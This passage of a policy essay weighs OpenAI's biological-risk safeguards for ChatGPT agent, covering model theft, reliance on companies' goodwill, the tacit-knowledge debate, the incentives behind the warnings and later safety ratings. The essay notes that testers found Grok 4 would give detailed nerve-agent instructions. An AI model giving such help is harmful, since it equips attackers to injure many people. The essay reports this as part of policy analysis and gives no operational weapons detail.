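This was a guess, because OpenAI had not said which kinds of attackers it could keep out. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a state might also steal a model and then sell it or store it carelessly, and it could then reach people the state never intended to help. Stopping criminals from breaking into OpenAI would not be enough to prevent this.

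He saw model theft and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as much bigger problems than misuse through a company's own service. A company can monitor its users and, in the worst case, shut the service down, but it cannot recall a stolen model. On this view, OpenAI published the most evidence about misuse through its own service, the easiest part of the problem.

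OpenAI gave UK AISI in-depth access to test safeguards against misuse, not security against theft. Stein-Perlman's criticism of OpenAI's security claims therefore still applies, even if government testers saw far more than the public did.

### Relying on companies' "good graces"

The day after ChatGPT agent came out, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI for its precautions but objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies to provide safeguards, when AI systems seemed to be reaching the point where they would pose a serious biological risk without them. Four days later, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) brought the "good graces" phrase to a wider audience. It also gave designing a virus as an example of what OpenAI feared, though designing a new threat is closer to the framework's Critical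 level than to High.

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, contrasted OpenAI with xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without publishing any safety information. Testers then found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so one company's caution does limited good if a similarly capable rival is careless.

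One argument for voluntary action is that it spread quickly. Within six weeks of Transformer's article, xAI had also acknowledged that Grok 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and said it had added filters. But Stein-Perlman's comparison shows how much the quality of such safeguards varied when each company set its own standard.

Governments have since become more involved. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act were due to begin that August, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes that order and similar restrictions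 on a later OpenAI model.

These changes address part of Transformer's criticism, since companies can no longer keep their frameworks entirely private and the US government has shown that it can act against a released model. But safety still depends partly on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI still decides what counts as High and which safeguards are sufficient, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

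### Is laboratory skill still the main barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have overestimated new technologies in this way since the 1980s. She thinks analysts pay too much attention to written instructions and too little to tacit knowledge gained through practice.

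Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce the weapon from them. Scientists from the original institute had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to the site took three more years. The whole effort took five years, even with state funding.

According to this argument, a chatbot would help less than it seems because some of the missing knowledge belongs to teams and organizations rather than to any one person. Novices would also struggle to recognize a model's mistakes, which also concerned the seven experts who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Even someone who made a dangerous biological agent would still have to produce enough of it, keep it stable and find a way to spread it.

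Several other writers make similar arguments. Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring and include a kind of muscle memory that current AI training does not capture. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* says AI could help with design but calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

The Soviet case may be a poor guide to terrorism, however, because the factory was trying to produce a military weapon and a small group might settle for something much cruder. A model could also be designated High while its user remained far from able to carry out a mass attack.

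Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the idea of tacit knowledge more directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND. They describe a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that models can put into words much of what such a project requires. They also asked three models from 2024 for help recreating a live virus and judged the guidance accurate.

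OpenAI never applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT-4o, one of those models. If Brent and McKelvey are right that such models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon, OpenAI acted too late. But they assessed the models' answers themselves and did not test whether a novice could ask the right questions or carry out the work.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, relies more on test results. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that even teams of experts scored only about 40% on SecureBio's virology test, slightly worse than the best model of early 2025. He thought this disproved the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, and complained that many skeptics had never heard of the test.

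Moulange acknowledged that a written test cannot measure physical skills, but he argued that AI could have helped earlier attackers avoid some mistakes, such as working with a harmless vaccine strain instead of a dangerous one. He also thought that few people want to cause mass deaths with a pathogen, though he did not think the number was zero.

For 2025 models, the laboratory evidence so far supports the skeptics more than it supports Moulange's argument. Active Site's trial found that AI did not clearly help novices complete the full sequence of tasks. NTI took this to suggest that tacit knowledge was still a significant barrier in mid-2025. A second laboratory study that NTI reviewed found higher completion rates with AI but was too small to be conclusive. NTI considers such studies much more informative than written tests.

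The barrier may have weakened since. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the Active Site trial found that novices had been held back by bad advice from the models as well as by poor technique. Newer models give better advice, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Nobody yet knows whether a novice using a 2026 model would do much better in a laboratory.

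Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to study how people use AI in laboratories before regulating it. That makes sense for permanent rules but is a weaker argument against OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had to choose safeguards before the first large trial had finished, and it could relax them later if the risk turned out to be small.

### Were the warnings exaggerated?

Some critics thought the warnings benefited those who issued them. Futurism described OpenAI's June 2025 warning as "bragging" that its upcoming models might be able to build new bioweapons. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous also suggests that it is powerful.

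The announcements do not fit the marketing explanation very well. In June, Johannes Heidecke said the concern was known threats, not new ones. OpenAI also stressed that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold, while a company that mainly wanted to boast could have announced that it had. The safeguards cost money and annoyed some scientists who were paying customers. OpenAI may still have gained a marketing benefit, but its motives do not settle whether the risk is real.

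Advocacy groups also have incentives, and Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an earlier part of Olvera's series, argues that they tend to focus on worst cases. It says that the people who know most about the risks work in laboratories and government and rarely write about them publicly, so the public debate makes attacks using AI seem closer than practitioners think they are. This may be true of many practitioners, but Ho and Berg found that virologists did not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than the other obstacles.

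Arnold and Mauroni, who have worked for many years on arms control and on military defense against chemical and biological weapons, worry more about what the warnings distract from. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), they argue that imagined AI weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the US government is closing offices that deal with such threats. They accept that concerns about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before those concerns displace existing ones.

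This is a stronger argument about government budgets than about OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI pays for its own filters, so they do not take money from defense against chemical weapons. Arnold and Mauroni also warn that companies could waste millions of dollars and lose public trust by treating every possible scenario as plausible. They suggest that companies help fund research on real attempts by terrorists and other groups to use such weapons. A University of Maryland database of these cases lost its US government funding in 2024. Better data could help OpenAI estimate how many people might try to misuse its models, which its capability tests cannot measure.

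### Later ratings and reviews

Independent ratings have placed OpenAI near the top of a low-scoring group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked it among the top three companies in December, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the institute's panel of seven experts lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C, but it still ranked second of nine companies.

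The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. This supports Teran's praise for the company's openness to outside scrutiny. But the institute recommended that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. A commitment to do so would have had no effect in July or August 2025, because OpenAI never found that either model had crossed one. To be useful for biology, the commitment would have to cover models that OpenAI treats as High without such a finding.

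The grades are a rough guide to this decision because they also cover subjects such as privacy and military use, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give the evidence. The specific recommendations are more useful than the difference between a C and a C+. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

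NTI reported in 2026 that, according to several experts, the field had produced many tests without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can translate the results into policy. This criticism applies to OpenAI, which has not defined "meaningful" help or an acceptable chance that its safeguards fail.

Safeguards on chatbots also do not cover specialized AI tools, such as those for designing proteins. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, examined these tools. According to a summary by the think tank BISI, only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Among the most capable tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open-source. OpenAI cannot control who downloads these tools, although it can limit how much ChatGPT helps people use them.
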